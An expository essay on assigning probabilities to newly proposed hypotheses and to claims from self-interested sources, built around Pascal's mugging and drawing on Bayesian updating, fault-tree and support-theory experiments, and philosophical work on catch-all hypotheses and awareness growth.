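# Assigning Probabilities to New Hypotheses and to Claims from Possibly Hostile Sources

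## Expected value, prior probability and the mugging case

The expected value of an action is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to it. Decision theorists treat choosing the action with the highest expected value as a rule of rational choice. Applying the rule requires a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each, and either can be unreliable. The decision-maker may have only just thought of a hypothesis and so have no considered probability for it, or the person who proposes it may profit if the decision-maker acts on it. Pascal's mugging, the best-known puzzle in this area, combines both problems and adds a consequence so large that hardly any probability seems small enough to offset it.

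In symbols, for an action A with possible outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on,

EV(A) = P(o₁ given A) × V(o₁) + P(o₂ given A) × V(o₂) + …

where V is the value of an outcome and P its probability, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula (with "utility" as the word for value) by a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. She thinks rain 60 per cent likely. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to her whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, which makes 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So she should take it.

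The sizes of the values matter as well as their order. If getting wet is worth 2, carrying the umbrella 4 and walking dry without it 8, the ranking of the outcomes has not changed, but leaving the umbrella behind now has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. Someone who can alter the values can therefore reverse the decision without changing any probabilities.

Probabilities change when evidence comes in. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before one takes the evidence into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

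posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The walker's 60 per cent probability of rain is equivalent to odds of 3 to 2. Suppose she looks out and sees a clear sky, and clear skies at that hour are three times as common before dry afternoons as before wet ones. The likelihood ratio for rain is then 1/3, so the odds drop to 1 to 2, a probability of one in three. On her original values, leaving the umbrella at home is now worth about 6.7 and taking it is worth 5, so she leaves it.

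A hypothesis that starts out improbable enough can remain improbable even after strong evidence for it. *Bayesian Updating*, Orloff and Bloom's (2022) notes for a course at MIT, gives the example of a disease that 0.5 per cent of people have and a test that comes out positive for 99 per cent of the sick and 2 per cent of the healthy. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 50, from roughly 1 to 200 to roughly 1 to 4, so the patient is probably well. This calculation requires a prior, because the likelihood ratio multiplies the prior odds.

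Both calculations also assume a complete list of the possible states of the world. In the standard theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, these states form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them obtains, so their probabilities sum to 1. The walker's states are rain and no rain. She has not thought of a gale that tears umbrellas apart, and because she assumes an umbrella will keep her dry, her calculation gives the same result as if such gales had probability zero. Yet she never judged them impossible or even improbable, because she was unaware of them. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson's central complaint about the standard theory is that it applies only once somebody has drawn up the list, and gives no guidance when the list turns out to be too short.

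### The mugging case

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, imagined a stranger who walks up and demands five dollars. If he doesn't get them, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. (The Matrix, after the film, is a simulated world that its inhabitants take for the real one.)

The computer scientist Donald Knuth devised the arrow notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. A tower of only four threes is a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, which is already far larger than the number of atoms in the known universe, something like 10⁸⁰. The stranger's number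 has four arrows.

The stranger's claim is absurd, and Yudkowsky grants that its probability must be tiny, but he argues that this is not enough to dismiss it. He uses a formal version of Occam's razor, Solomonoff induction, in which each hypothesis is a computer program and the prior halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. The stranger's magic powers take only a few English words to mention, but a full description would have to include a world that is a simulation, an outer environment able to run arbitrarily large computations, and a man inside the simulation who is in contact with an operator outside it. Each of these details adds bits, so the prior shrinks exponentially.

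The number itself adds almost nothing to the length of the description, because a short program computes 3↑↑↑↑3. Going from three arrows to four adds about one symbol. If that symbol takes ten bits, the prior falls by a factor of about a thousand, while the stakes grow from the tower just described to a number that makes the tower negligible. The penalty depends only on the program's length, not its running time or memory use, so the size of the threatened population adds nothing beyond the bits needed to specify it. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, the result is still approximately 3↑↑↑↑3.

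The name refers to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs any finite loss from believing in God. A standard answer is that there are many possible gods, including (in Yudkowsky's example) a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven, so the infinite rewards cancel out. The finite version is harder to answer this way. The calculation depends on the difference between the probability that the people die if the listener refuses and the probability that they die if she pays. One commenter under the post objected that the two should be equal, since a being with such powers might just as well kill the people because it was paid. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance. If the second commenter is even slightly right, the probabilities differ, and the difference is multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3.

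Yudkowsky worried that a threat like the mugger's could override everything else in the calculations of an artificial intelligence whose priors approximated Solomonoff induction. A person would laugh off the threat and act on the most likely explanation, that the stranger wants easy money, but the machine would have no such reflex. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but he had no solution and asked his readers for help.

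Two years later, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a three-page dialogue in *Analysis*, brought the puzzle to the philosophy journals. It replaced the threat with an offer and used numbers small enough to write out. A mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Blaise Pascal in an alley and asks for his wallet, promising to bring back double its contents tomorrow. Pascal declines, and declines again at ten times the contents. When the mugger asks how likely he is to keep a promise, Pascal says one in a thousand, so the mugger offers two thousand times the contents. Pascal still refuses. His wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks the mugger is much less likely to pay him 20,000 livres than 100, because he doubts that the man has so much money.

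The mugger changes his argument and claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can deliver any finite amount of happiness he promises. Pascal is vulnerable to this because he sets no upper limit on value and counts 2,000 happy days as exactly twice as good as 1,000. He assigns a probability of one in a quadrillion to the mugger having magic powers, and one in 10 quadrillion to the mugger having them and being willing to honour any promise. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life.

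The naive approach is to assign the claim a small probability, multiply it by the claimed stakes, and act on the product. Here, a kept promise is worth 10¹⁸ happy days and the probability that the mugger keeps it is 10⁻¹⁶, so the expected value is 100 happy days. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, leaving a surplus of 99, or "nearly 100" as the mugger puts it, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

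Any probability below 10⁻¹⁸ would have made this offer a bad one for Pascal, but the mugger names his reward after hearing the probability, so he could have added zeros. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) picks up the dialogue at this point and has Pascal refuse to quote odds in advance, because the second player always wins a contest to name the higher number. His objection is fair. Earlier in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal rightly lowered his probability as the offer rose from 100 livres to 20,000. His mistake was agreeing to give one probability for *any* promise, however generous, since that probability could not fall as the promise grew.

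Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries to repair the mistake with a schedule that gives a promise of x happy days the probability 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)). Because the probability eventually falls as fast as the reward rises, their product stays below one millionth of a day however large x becomes, and no single promise is worth a wallet. Solomonoff induction cannot supply such a schedule, since some enormous values of x have very short descriptions. In the dialogue, the mugger responds by producing a boss, who claims that for an offer of x days, 2ˣ colleagues are silently promising the same. The sum Pascal must now calculate grows without limit. When he draws up a steeper schedule to stop this, the mugger objects, with some justification, that Pascal is inventing probabilities to fit the answer he wants.

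### Three problems in one story

Branwen (2009), in *Notes on Pascal's mugging*, thought the case involved two problems, a flaw in how the agent forms beliefs and a separate difficulty with events that have low probability and high payoff. The problem with beliefs also has two parts. Pascal had never considered Operators of the Seventh Dimension before that evening, and he would have had trouble assigning them a probability even if an honest friend had mentioned them. The man who mentioned them also wanted Pascal's wallet, which gave him a reason to lie. New hypotheses often come from hostile sources, but either problem can occur without the other, and without extraordinary stakes.

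For novelty without hostility, take a case from Steele and Stefánsson. A conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and is thinking of releasing a moth that may eat it. She gives a probability of 0.9 to the moth's eating the cactus and 0.1 to its failing. Put illustrative values on the outcomes: 10 if the cactus goes, −1 for a wasted release, 0 for carrying on as before. Releasing the moth comes to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9, and the decision looks easy. Then a colleague remarks that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. If that would be worth −40, the release is still a good idea as long as the probability of it is below about 18 per cent, and a bad idea above that. She has been aware of the possibility for one minute. Bayes' rule is no help yet, because she has no prior odds to multiply. The colleague gains nothing either way, the stakes are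 some plants, and the probability in question is of a perfectly ordinary size. (In Australia in the 1920s the real moth did destroy the cactus. Some other pest controls introduced there ended badly.)

Bostrom's mugger provides an example of hostility without novelty before he mentions any magic. Everybody knows that people promise to return money and don't. On the naive calculation, one chance in a thousand of 20,000 livres is worth 20 livres, twice what is in the wallet, so Pascal ought to accept. But the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents only because Pascal has just said "1 in a 1,000". He loses nothing by making the promise and gets the wallet whether or not he means to keep his word, so he has a reason to lie that a disinterested informant would lack. The sum is large for Pascal but nowhere near astronomical. A rule that capped the value of any outcome at, say, a trillion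 happy lives would deal with the threat to 3↑↑↑↑3 people, but this offer would look exactly as good as before. The cap wouldn't help the conservationist either.

Large stakes cause problems even when the claim is familiar and the listener doesn't have to trust anyone. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later dialogue modelled on Bostrom's, a man in a quiet pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He claims no magic powers. His argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the realistic but infinitesimal probability that an everyday action affects the fate of humanity. The listener could check the facts himself and would still face a minute probability multiplied by a vast number of lives. The leverage penalty is a response to this problem in particular. It lowers a hypothesis's prior in proportion to the number of people the listener would be uniquely placed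 to affect.

Expected value calculations can fail even without the stranger. LessWrong's reference page *Pascal's Mugging* reports a proof that Peter de Blanc published in 2007. If an agent gives some probability to every computable hypothesis and places no upper limit on the value its observations can have, then the expected value of every action is undefined, because the sum that defines it does not converge.

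## Why a probability made up on the spot misleads

Bostrom's Pascal assigns a probability to the claim about the Seventh Dimension moments after hearing it. He has no record of past Operators and no theory that yields a number, so he picks one in a quadrillion because it sounds suitably small. Whether it is small enough depends on how many other claims deserve at least that probability, which someone who has just heard a single story is in a poor position to judge.

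### The one-in-a-million floor

A listener who replies that the claim has practically no chance of being true will be told that nobody can be that sure. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a sequel to his original post, the mugger asks his victim whether he could make 3↑↑↑3 statements one after another and be wrong only about once. He couldn't, because people misremember, miscalculate and hallucinate. Probably nobody could make even a million statements on assorted subjects with only one mistake. On this argument, nobody is entitled to a probability below about one in a million for anything. With that floor, the mugger only has to name stakes worth more than a million times his price.

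A floor of one in a million breaks the rules of probability. If at most one of a set of hypotheses can be true, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Suppose a speaker has two million such stories. In the first, exactly one Operator runs our world, in the second exactly two, and so on. The listener has never heard any of them before, so each gets at least one in a million, and the total is at least 2. She would also lose money by betting on these beliefs. A ticket that pays a million dollars if a given story is true is worth at least a dollar to her, so she should be willing to buy all two million tickets for two million dollars. Since at most one can pay out, she is certain to lose at least a million.

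A floor of one in a million fails even without a storyteller. Twenty-one tosses of a coin have 2,097,152 possible sequences, and exactly one of them will come up, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but the floor would make them add up to about 2.1. Anyone who thinks the coin is fair rightly gives each sequence a probability of less than one in two million. Evidence can still overcome a probability that small. As *Pascal's Muggle* points out, someone who tosses a coin 20 times and notes the result ends up believing in a sequence that had one chance in 1,048,576 beforehand. She is right to believe it because what she saw is more than a million times more likely if that sequence came up than if it didn't.

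Yudkowsky's character answers the mugger along these lines. He will be wrong about many things if he makes enough statements, but this can't raise the probability of arbitrary statements above what his prior gives them, because then his prior would sum to more than 1. Similarly, a listener might sensibly allow one chance in a thousand that her whole picture of the world is badly wrong. That thousandth has to cover every way the picture could be wrong, including countless ways that nobody has described. The Operator's story can get only a share of it, whereas the floor gives the story a fixed probability however many alternatives there are.

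General fallibility matters when the list of possibilities is short. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses, who has been wrong in one similar case out of fifty, shouldn't claim million-to-one confidence in her choice, because whenever she is wrong the other diagnosis is right. The mugger's case is different because his story is only one of many ways the listener could be wrong.

Still, this reply shows only that unheard stories can't all have a probability of one in a million, not that this one has less. A listener could coherently give the Operator a millionth and nearly all his rivals far less, but she would need a reason to favour him. Her own fallibility isn't such a reason, because it applies equally to all of them. Yudkowsky's character says there must be some condition a hypothesis has to meet before anyone needs to worry about being overconfident in rejecting it, but the mugger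 interrupts before he can say what it is.

### Evidence that is only imagined

A gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky and interrupts the character, who stares, hands over the five dollars and asks to hear more. The scene then turns out to have been a thought experiment, and the sky above the alley is normal. The mugger argues that since the character would have taken him seriously after seeing the gap, the character's prior can't have been as low as claimed.

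Bayes' rule also works backwards, so a person can infer her prior from the strength of some evidence and the probability she would assign after seeing it. A listener might say the story has a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, but admit that a burning sky would be a billion times as probable if it were true, and that after seeing one she would think the man as likely to be honest as not. Dividing even odds by a billion gives a prior of about one in a billion, a million times the figure she stated. If the man offers to save a trillion lives, this raises the expected value of his offer from a thousandth of a life to a thousand lives.

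Yudkowsky's character admits that he is being incoherent, but says this is acceptable because someone without infinite computing power can't know everything his own assumptions imply. In mathematics, for example, he may give an unfamiliar theorem X a probability of 50 per cent. If he is then shown a lemma Y that looks very likely and clearly implies X, he will give 90 per cent to X and Y both being true. The two answers are inconsistent, because a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts. But he has learned something about what his axioms imply, and if asked about X again he will say 91 per cent.

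He treats the burning sky the same way. If it really appeared, he wouldn't just multiply one in a quadrillion by a billion and conclude that the probability was now one in a million. He would suspect that the evidence was weaker than it looked or that the original figure had been a mistake, because a reasoner with well-calibrated priors should almost never see such strong evidence for something so improbable. Only a real event can make him reconsider the prior in this way; as he tells the mugger, "you can't just ask me to imagine it".

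Imagined evidence is sometimes a good guide to a prior. If a woman would begin to think a two-headed coin as likely as a fair one after ten heads in a row, we can reasonably infer that she puts the prior odds at about one in a thousand. This works because she knows how often each kind of coin lands heads. She doesn't know how often people see burning skies because they are drugged, dreaming or fooled by a projection, so the billion in the example is as made up as the quadrillion.

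The mugger's method can also produce priors that total more than 1. He could ask the listener to imagine two million different skies, each giving million-to-one evidence for a different story. She would probably be as shaken by the last as by the first. If each reaction revealed a prior, she would have two million priors of about one in a million, which would again total 2. So her imagined reactions can't all accurately reflect what she believes now.

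### The named hypothesis and its unnamed rivals

Only evidence that points to one story in particular would justify picking it out of two million. In Yudkowsky's essay *Privileging the Hypothesis*, the police of Largeville, a town of a million people, are investigating a murder with no fingerprints and no witnesses. A detective says that nothing singles anybody out, but suggests they consider the possibility that Mortimer Q. Snodgrass of 128 Ordinary Lane did it. Yudkowsky calls this privileging the hypothesis, which means singling out one possibility for attention without evidence that justifies doing so.

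Most of the evidence it takes to identify a murderer goes into narrowing the suspects to a few, and in Snodgrass's case nobody has gathered any of it. One bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2, enough to halve the number of candidates. Yudkowsky imagines a billion boxes with a diamond in one of them. It takes 27 bits to get down to about ten boxes, and only 4 more to have a better than even chance of picking the right one. Similarly, in Largeville it takes 17 bits to reduce a million suspects to about eight, and another 3 to reach roughly even odds.

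Later evidence makes a made-up probability more misleading. Suppose three detectives each name a personal enemy as the suspect: brown-haired Mortimer, black-haired Frederick, and blonde Helen. A witness then reports that the killer had brown hair. If half the town has brown hair, this raises Mortimer's probability only from one in a million to one in 500,000, but it looks like proof of his guilt to anyone considering just the three named suspects.

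A listener who does the naive calculation considers only the possibility that the man in front of her will save a vast number of people if she pays him five dollars. She omits the possibility that a second man, two streets away, would save just as many if she kept the five dollars for him. Nobody mentioned him, so that possibility counts as zero in her sum, like the gale in the umbrella example.

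When people are unsure in general, they tend to give extra probability to whichever hypothesis has been named. *Privileging the Hypothesis* gives the example of a creationist who points to some disputed detail of evolutionary theory and concludes that intelligent design may be right. The dispute is between naturalistic accounts of evolution, so it should shift probability mostly among those accounts. Very little should go to non-naturalistic accounts, and there is no reason to give that little to one in particular. Similarly, a listener can admit that she doesn't know the ultimate nature of reality without conceding anything about Operators.

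Merely considering a hypothesis does an ideal reasoner no harm, since she could think about Snodgrass all day and keep the probability at one in a million. Yudkowsky's complaint is that people treat anything they are thinking about as a serious contender. The charge of privileging a hypothesis is also easier to make than to prove, because it relies on a view of how the alternatives compare. Yudkowsky levels it at the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had suggested that future evidence might yet favour a single-world interpretation of quantum mechanics over the many-worlds one. The charge is fair only if single-world theories are as contrived as Yudkowsky thinks, which is what the two were arguing about.

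The rule also doesn't justify ignoring all new ideas, because some come with evidence. Hearsay about Snodgrass gives a detective a reason to investigate, even if no court would admit it. The colleague who warned the conservationist about her moth also had a reason, since an insect brought in to eat one plant may well eat others.

### Does an opposite hypothesis cancel it?

A tempting repair is to put one of the missing rivals back by hand, namely the mirror image in which paying kills the people. If V is the number of lives, p the probability that paying saves them and q the probability that it kills them, then the two stories together contribute

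V × (p − q)

and if p equals q the contribution is zero, whatever V is. The commenter under Yudkowsky's original *Pascal's Mugging* who thought the two probabilities should be equal compared the case to typing the letters QWERTYUIOP. Some badly programmed overlord might respond to those keystrokes with near-infinite suffering, but he might just as easily respond by saving lives. Nothing connects the letters with one outcome more than the other, and nobody hesitates to type them.

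*Pascal's Muggle* replies that no law requires p and q to be equal. Even if they were exactly equal before the man spoke, they would stay equal only if he were exactly as likely to say he would save people when he meant to kill them as when he meant to save them. Even a small difference matters. If V is 10²⁰ lives and p is 10⁻¹⁶, the naive calculation gives 10,000 expected lives saved. If q is one per cent smaller than p, the opposite possibility cancels 99 per cent of that, which leaves 100 expected lives saved for five dollars. To get below one life, p and q must agree to within one part in ten thousand. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, they would have to agree to more decimal places than anybody could write down.

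The difference might also favour refusing. Another commenter argued that figures on how often people keep their word tell us little about a being who claims not to be an ordinary person, and that if he is an ordinary person, he has just told an outrageous lie for profit. Someone replied that the link between word and deed would be weaker in such a being but still above zero. Neither commenter had any way to measure it. If they can't settle the sign of p − q, the listener has an enormous term that may favour either paying or refusing, which is no better for making a decision than an enormous term in favour of paying.

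When the stakes are modest, rough cancellation is enough. Say a lucky charm has one chance in ten thousand of bringing a hundred dollars' worth of good luck and about the same chance of bringing as much bad luck. If the two chances differ by five per cent, the charm's expected value is a twentieth of a cent either way, so it doesn't matter which chance is larger. The naive calculation does leave out terms that matter, as the cancellation argument claims, but the argument fails in the mugging case because those terms would have to add up to exactly zero.

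### How a description changes the estimate

Psychologists have measured how leaving something out of a list affects people's estimates. Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches, to estimate the risk of failure. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that won't start. They showed experienced mechanics a version with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". One group saw the whole tree, imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group did the same using a tree with three branches removed.

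Suppose the first group put 40 of the 100 cases under the three branches that the second group never saw, and 8 under "all other problems". If the second group had the same beliefs about cars, it should put 48 under "all other problems", because removing branches from a diagram doesn't make those problems any less common. People in the study adjusted far less than this. Fischhoff and colleagues found that both college students and experienced mechanics were quite insensitive to what was missing. The "all other problems" branch is a small catch-all, the hypothesis that the cause is none of those listed, and people put too few cases under it.

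Adding more detail to the tree's branches had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made people judge that kind of fault to be more important. People seem to judge a possibility more important when it has its own place on the list, and a stranger can give it that place simply by mentioning it.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the same shortfall. People may not think of the missing causes (availability), may be unsure what each branch covers and move the missing causes into a neighbouring one (ambiguity), or may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). If credibility explains the low estimates, they might not be a mistake, because trusting a competent engineer's list is reasonable. Forgetting about the ignition, however, is a mistake whoever drew the tree.

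The same year, Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offered a general account. It holds that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. "Death due to an accident" and "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" cover exactly the same deaths. In the theory each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how much evidence for it the person can call to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H rather than an alternative A is

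s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Spelling out what a description covers, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, generally increases its support. Suppose "accident" has a support of 20 and "natural causes" 80, so an accident is judged 20 per cent likely. If listing drowning, electrocution and other accidents brings more cases to mind and raises the support for accidents to 30, the judged probability rises to 30/110, or about 27 per cent, although the actual causes of death haven't changed. If the list spells out the natural causes instead, the judged probability of an accident falls, again with no change in the actual causes.

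The experiments matched both predictions. People judged death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" to be more probable than death from "natural causes". Tversky and Koehler also tested whether people were taking the wording as a hint from the experimenter, much as the credibility explanation suggests for the fault tree. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit gave no hint about the answer, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent, so it is hard to explain the whole effect as a sensible inference from the question. The excess was larger when people judged the probability of a single case than when they judged frequencies. A listener may therefore do somewhat better to ask how many of a thousand strangers with such a story would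 be telling the truth than to ask how likely this one is to be telling it.

Later work has supported the general finding better than the formula. When people divide the possibilities into just two, the formula implies that their two judgments add up to exactly 1. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found some pairs that added up to more than 1 and others that added up to less, and they proposed an extension of the theory to allow for both. So judgments can be too high or too low to be coherent even when people consider only one alternative.

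The conservationist's decision depended on whether the probability of serious harm was below about 18 per cent, and an effect of ordinary size could change it. If asked whether the moth might do serious harm, she might say 10 per cent. If asked separately about damage to native plants, damage to crops, harm to other insects and anything else, she might give figures that add up to 25 per cent, even if she counted each outcome only once. If all these harms are about equally bad, she should release the moth on the first figure but not on the second. She can't conclude that the second figure is too high just because the separate questions produced it. The mechanics who saw the shortened tree gave too little weight to faults they repaired for a living, and her 10 per cent may be too low for the same reason.

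## Keeping probability in reserve for unknown hypotheses

The shortened fault tree at least had a catch-all branch for "all other problems". Adding a catch-all to any list of hypotheses makes the list complete, because the truth is either one of the named hypotheses or something else.

To use the catch-all in an expected value calculation, a decision-maker needs its probability, a likelihood for each piece of evidence (how probable that evidence would be if none of the named hypotheses were true), and a value for the outcome of each action in that case. She can work out such numbers for a named hypothesis from its content, but the catch-all's only content is that the named hypotheses are false.

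### The problem of new theories

Without a catch-all hypothesis, the standard theory must assign probability 0 to any hypothesis that somebody thinks of later, because the probabilities of the named hypotheses already add up to 1. Evidence can't raise that probability, because 0 multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still 0. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, applies this to general relativity, which no nineteenth-century physicist had considered. Someone who followed the standard rules would have had to give the theory probability 0 when Einstein published it, and keep it there whatever astronomers later observed.

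The philosopher Clark Glymour raised the problem in 1980, along with a related one about old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and physicists saw Einstein's explanation of the shift as strong support for his theory. But in Bayesian terms, evidence supports a theory by raising its probability when someone learns the evidence, and the shift was already known when Einstein explained it in 1915. As Aronowitz recounts in *The Problem of New Theories*, Glymour expected the reply that an ideal Bayesian "would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory", because such a reasoner would have had every theory in mind from the start. Glymour thought this reply gave up on explaining how even ideal scientists argue.

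In Aronowitz's example, she finds pears in the fridge and supposes that her roommate went shopping. Then she notices that the pears have leaves and no stickers, and it occurs to her that her friend Nina, who grows pears, may have made a surprise visit. Bayes' rule eliminates the possibilities that the evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It can't introduce the hypothesis that Nina visited, because that wasn't among the original possibilities.

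Abner Shimony proposed the catch-all in 1970 as a way for scientists to keep an open mind. If "something else" already has some probability, a new theory can take a share of it and the old theories can keep theirs. John Earman, who in 1992 described this as shaving the new theory off the catch-all, objected that later theories get less and less. Suppose the reserve starts at 10 per cent and each new theory takes half of what is left. The first gets 5 per cent and the tenth gets about one in ten thousand, although coming tenth doesn't make a theory less likely to be true. He also thought that shaving was a poor description of scientific revolutions, in which a radically new theory upsets the old probabilities.

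### The food inspector

Shimony recommended giving the catch-all no numerical prior. In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) show what a reasoner can still infer without one, using an approach they call open-minded Bayesianism. In their example, a food inspector visits a restaurant anonymously, orders five dishes and tests each for salmonella with a strip that she assumes is perfectly reliable. Each dish has a 1 per cent chance of being infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions, and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five dishes test positive.

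The likelihood of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 for a careless one. The likelihood ratio is 3.2 million, so if she started with even odds and considered only these two hypotheses, she would now be practically certain that the kitchen is careless. But even a careless kitchen would produce five positives only about once in 3,000 visits, so she wonders whether the strips were contaminated. If they were, every test would be positive and the likelihood of her result would be 1.

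Wenmackers and Romeijn represent the inspector's state of mind before this thought by giving the catch-all a prior of τ, an unspecified number between 0 and 1. The two kitchen hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ. The likelihood of five positives under the catch-all is another unspecified number, x. Since the total probability of the evidence now contains the unknown term τ × x, she can't calculate how probable it is that the kitchen is careless. She can still compare the two kitchens, because the unknown terms are the same for both and cancel:

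P(careless) / P(careful) = [(1 − τ) × ½ × 0.00032] / [(1 − τ) × ½ × 10⁻¹⁰] = 3,200,000

When she thinks of the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated, she takes it out of the catch-all and gives it the prior she would have given it at the start. If all three named hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips are now 1 / 0.00032 = 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. The evidence she already had confirms the new hypothesis.

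Equal priors favor the new hypothesis too much. If strips are contaminated on one visit in a thousand and she divides the remaining probability evenly between the two kinds of kitchen, contamination is still more probable than the careless kitchen, but only by about 6 to 1. If they are contaminated on one visit in ten thousand, the careless kitchen is more probable by 1.6 to 1. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using base rates or other objective information to set these retroactive priors, and an inspector could probably find out how often strips go bad. She needs a check like this because anyone can design a hypothesis to fit evidence they already have. For example, the hypothesis that a prankster doctored exactly these five strips also makes the result certain, and only its lower prior makes it less probable than ordinary contamination.

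Wenmackers and Romeijn call the method described so far the vocal version because its formulas include the unknown numbers. In their silent version, the inspector leaves out the catch-all and treats all her probabilities as conditional on one of the named hypotheses being true. This is simpler, but when a new hypothesis arrives, she can choose its posterior directly, so the old evidence may have no influence on it. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend using the vocal version whenever the list of hypotheses changes and the silent version otherwise.

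The inspector could instead put limits on the likelihood she can't state, since it must lie between 0 and 1. If she sets τ at 1 per cent, the catch-all's probability after one positive strip is between 0 and 9 per cent. The upper limit rises to 34 per cent after two positives and 98 per cent after five. In this case the widening range is a useful warning that something is wrong with her list of hypotheses. But the upper limit also rises when nothing is wrong. Any exact sequence of 20 tosses of a fair coin has less than one chance in a million, while the catch-all may contain a hypothesis that made that sequence certain. With the same 1 per cent reserve, the upper limit after 20 ordinary tosses is over 99.9 per cent.

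Ratios between named hypotheses avoid this problem, but they aren't enough for making decisions. To decide whether to close the restaurant, the inspector needs to know how probable it is that the kitchen is careless, not just that this is more probable than some alternative. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their theory gives only conditional beliefs. Their answer to Earman has the same limitation. They say the reserve can't run out because τ has no definite value and may be as close to 1 as one likes, but they concede that his worry returns once someone fixes a value.

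### Whether "something else" can have a probability

Wenmackers and Romeijn don't give τ a value because they think nobody could sensibly choose one. Scientists judge the prior of a named theory partly by comparing it with its rivals, and the catch-all gives them nothing to compare. Romanovskiy likens it to a container full of names for theories nobody has thought of. We don't know how big the container is, how many names it holds, what they are, or what any of them refers to. In 1995, the philosopher Patrick Maher suggested that we could refer to future theories by their order of arrival and estimate their virtues, such as simplicity and scope. Romanovskiy replies that we can't assess the simplicity of something whose content is completely hidden. He thinks in some cases we can't even call the catch-all likely or unlikely.

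De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that a person can know a good deal about the container for unknown hypotheses without knowing what is in it. Her main example is a person who has received a wrapped book. He has thought of novels and poetry but has never heard of short stories. If he knows that the giver loves experimental literature, he has good reason to think the book is probably neither a novel nor poetry. Similarly, a physicist who knows that later generations abandoned many successful theories may be confident that today's theories will also be abandoned, without any idea what will replace them.

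De Canson also doubts that the catch-all is especially hard to understand. Suppose a physicist tells a layman that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, and that there may be others. The layman understands the first two no better than "something else", yet nobody calls the first two defective. It can also be hard to assign probabilities to named hypotheses. The man with the parcel might know exactly what novels and poems are and have no idea which his friend would choose. If we excluded propositions from the theory because they were difficult, we would exclude many that people use the theory for.

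Her positive argument is that the orthodox theory always required a catch-all. In the version she defends, the hypotheses must together cover everything possible, and anyone who has a probability for a proposition must also have one for its negation. Someone who considers that the book may be a novel or poems must therefore have a probability for its being neither, even if he never expects to hear of another genre. "Neither a novel nor poems" is then an ordinary proposition, like "no rain".

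On this account, which de Canson calls the refinement view, becoming aware of a possibility means learning to draw a distinction. Say the man gives 50 per cent to a novel, 20 to poems and 30 to something else. When he hears of short stories, he divides the 30 into, for instance, 20 for stories and 10 for anything else. Likewise, when he learns that poems can be in verse or in prose, he divides the 20 he gave to poems. Whether he should leave the totals for novels and poems unchanged is a separate question, which depends on the rule called reverse Bayesianism.

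The view has trouble with someone who is convinced that novels and poems are the only possible kinds of book, because he has no leftover probability to divide. De Canson treats this as an instance of an existing problem with the orthodox theory, which expects people to recognise every necessary truth. That is a fair reply to the charge that awareness growth creates a *new* difficulty, but it doesn't help the man with his parcel. Aronowitz makes the related complaint that the catch-all is often an inaccurate description of people's minds. The walker who never thought of gales had set aside no probability for them, although De Canson's argument shows that she should have.

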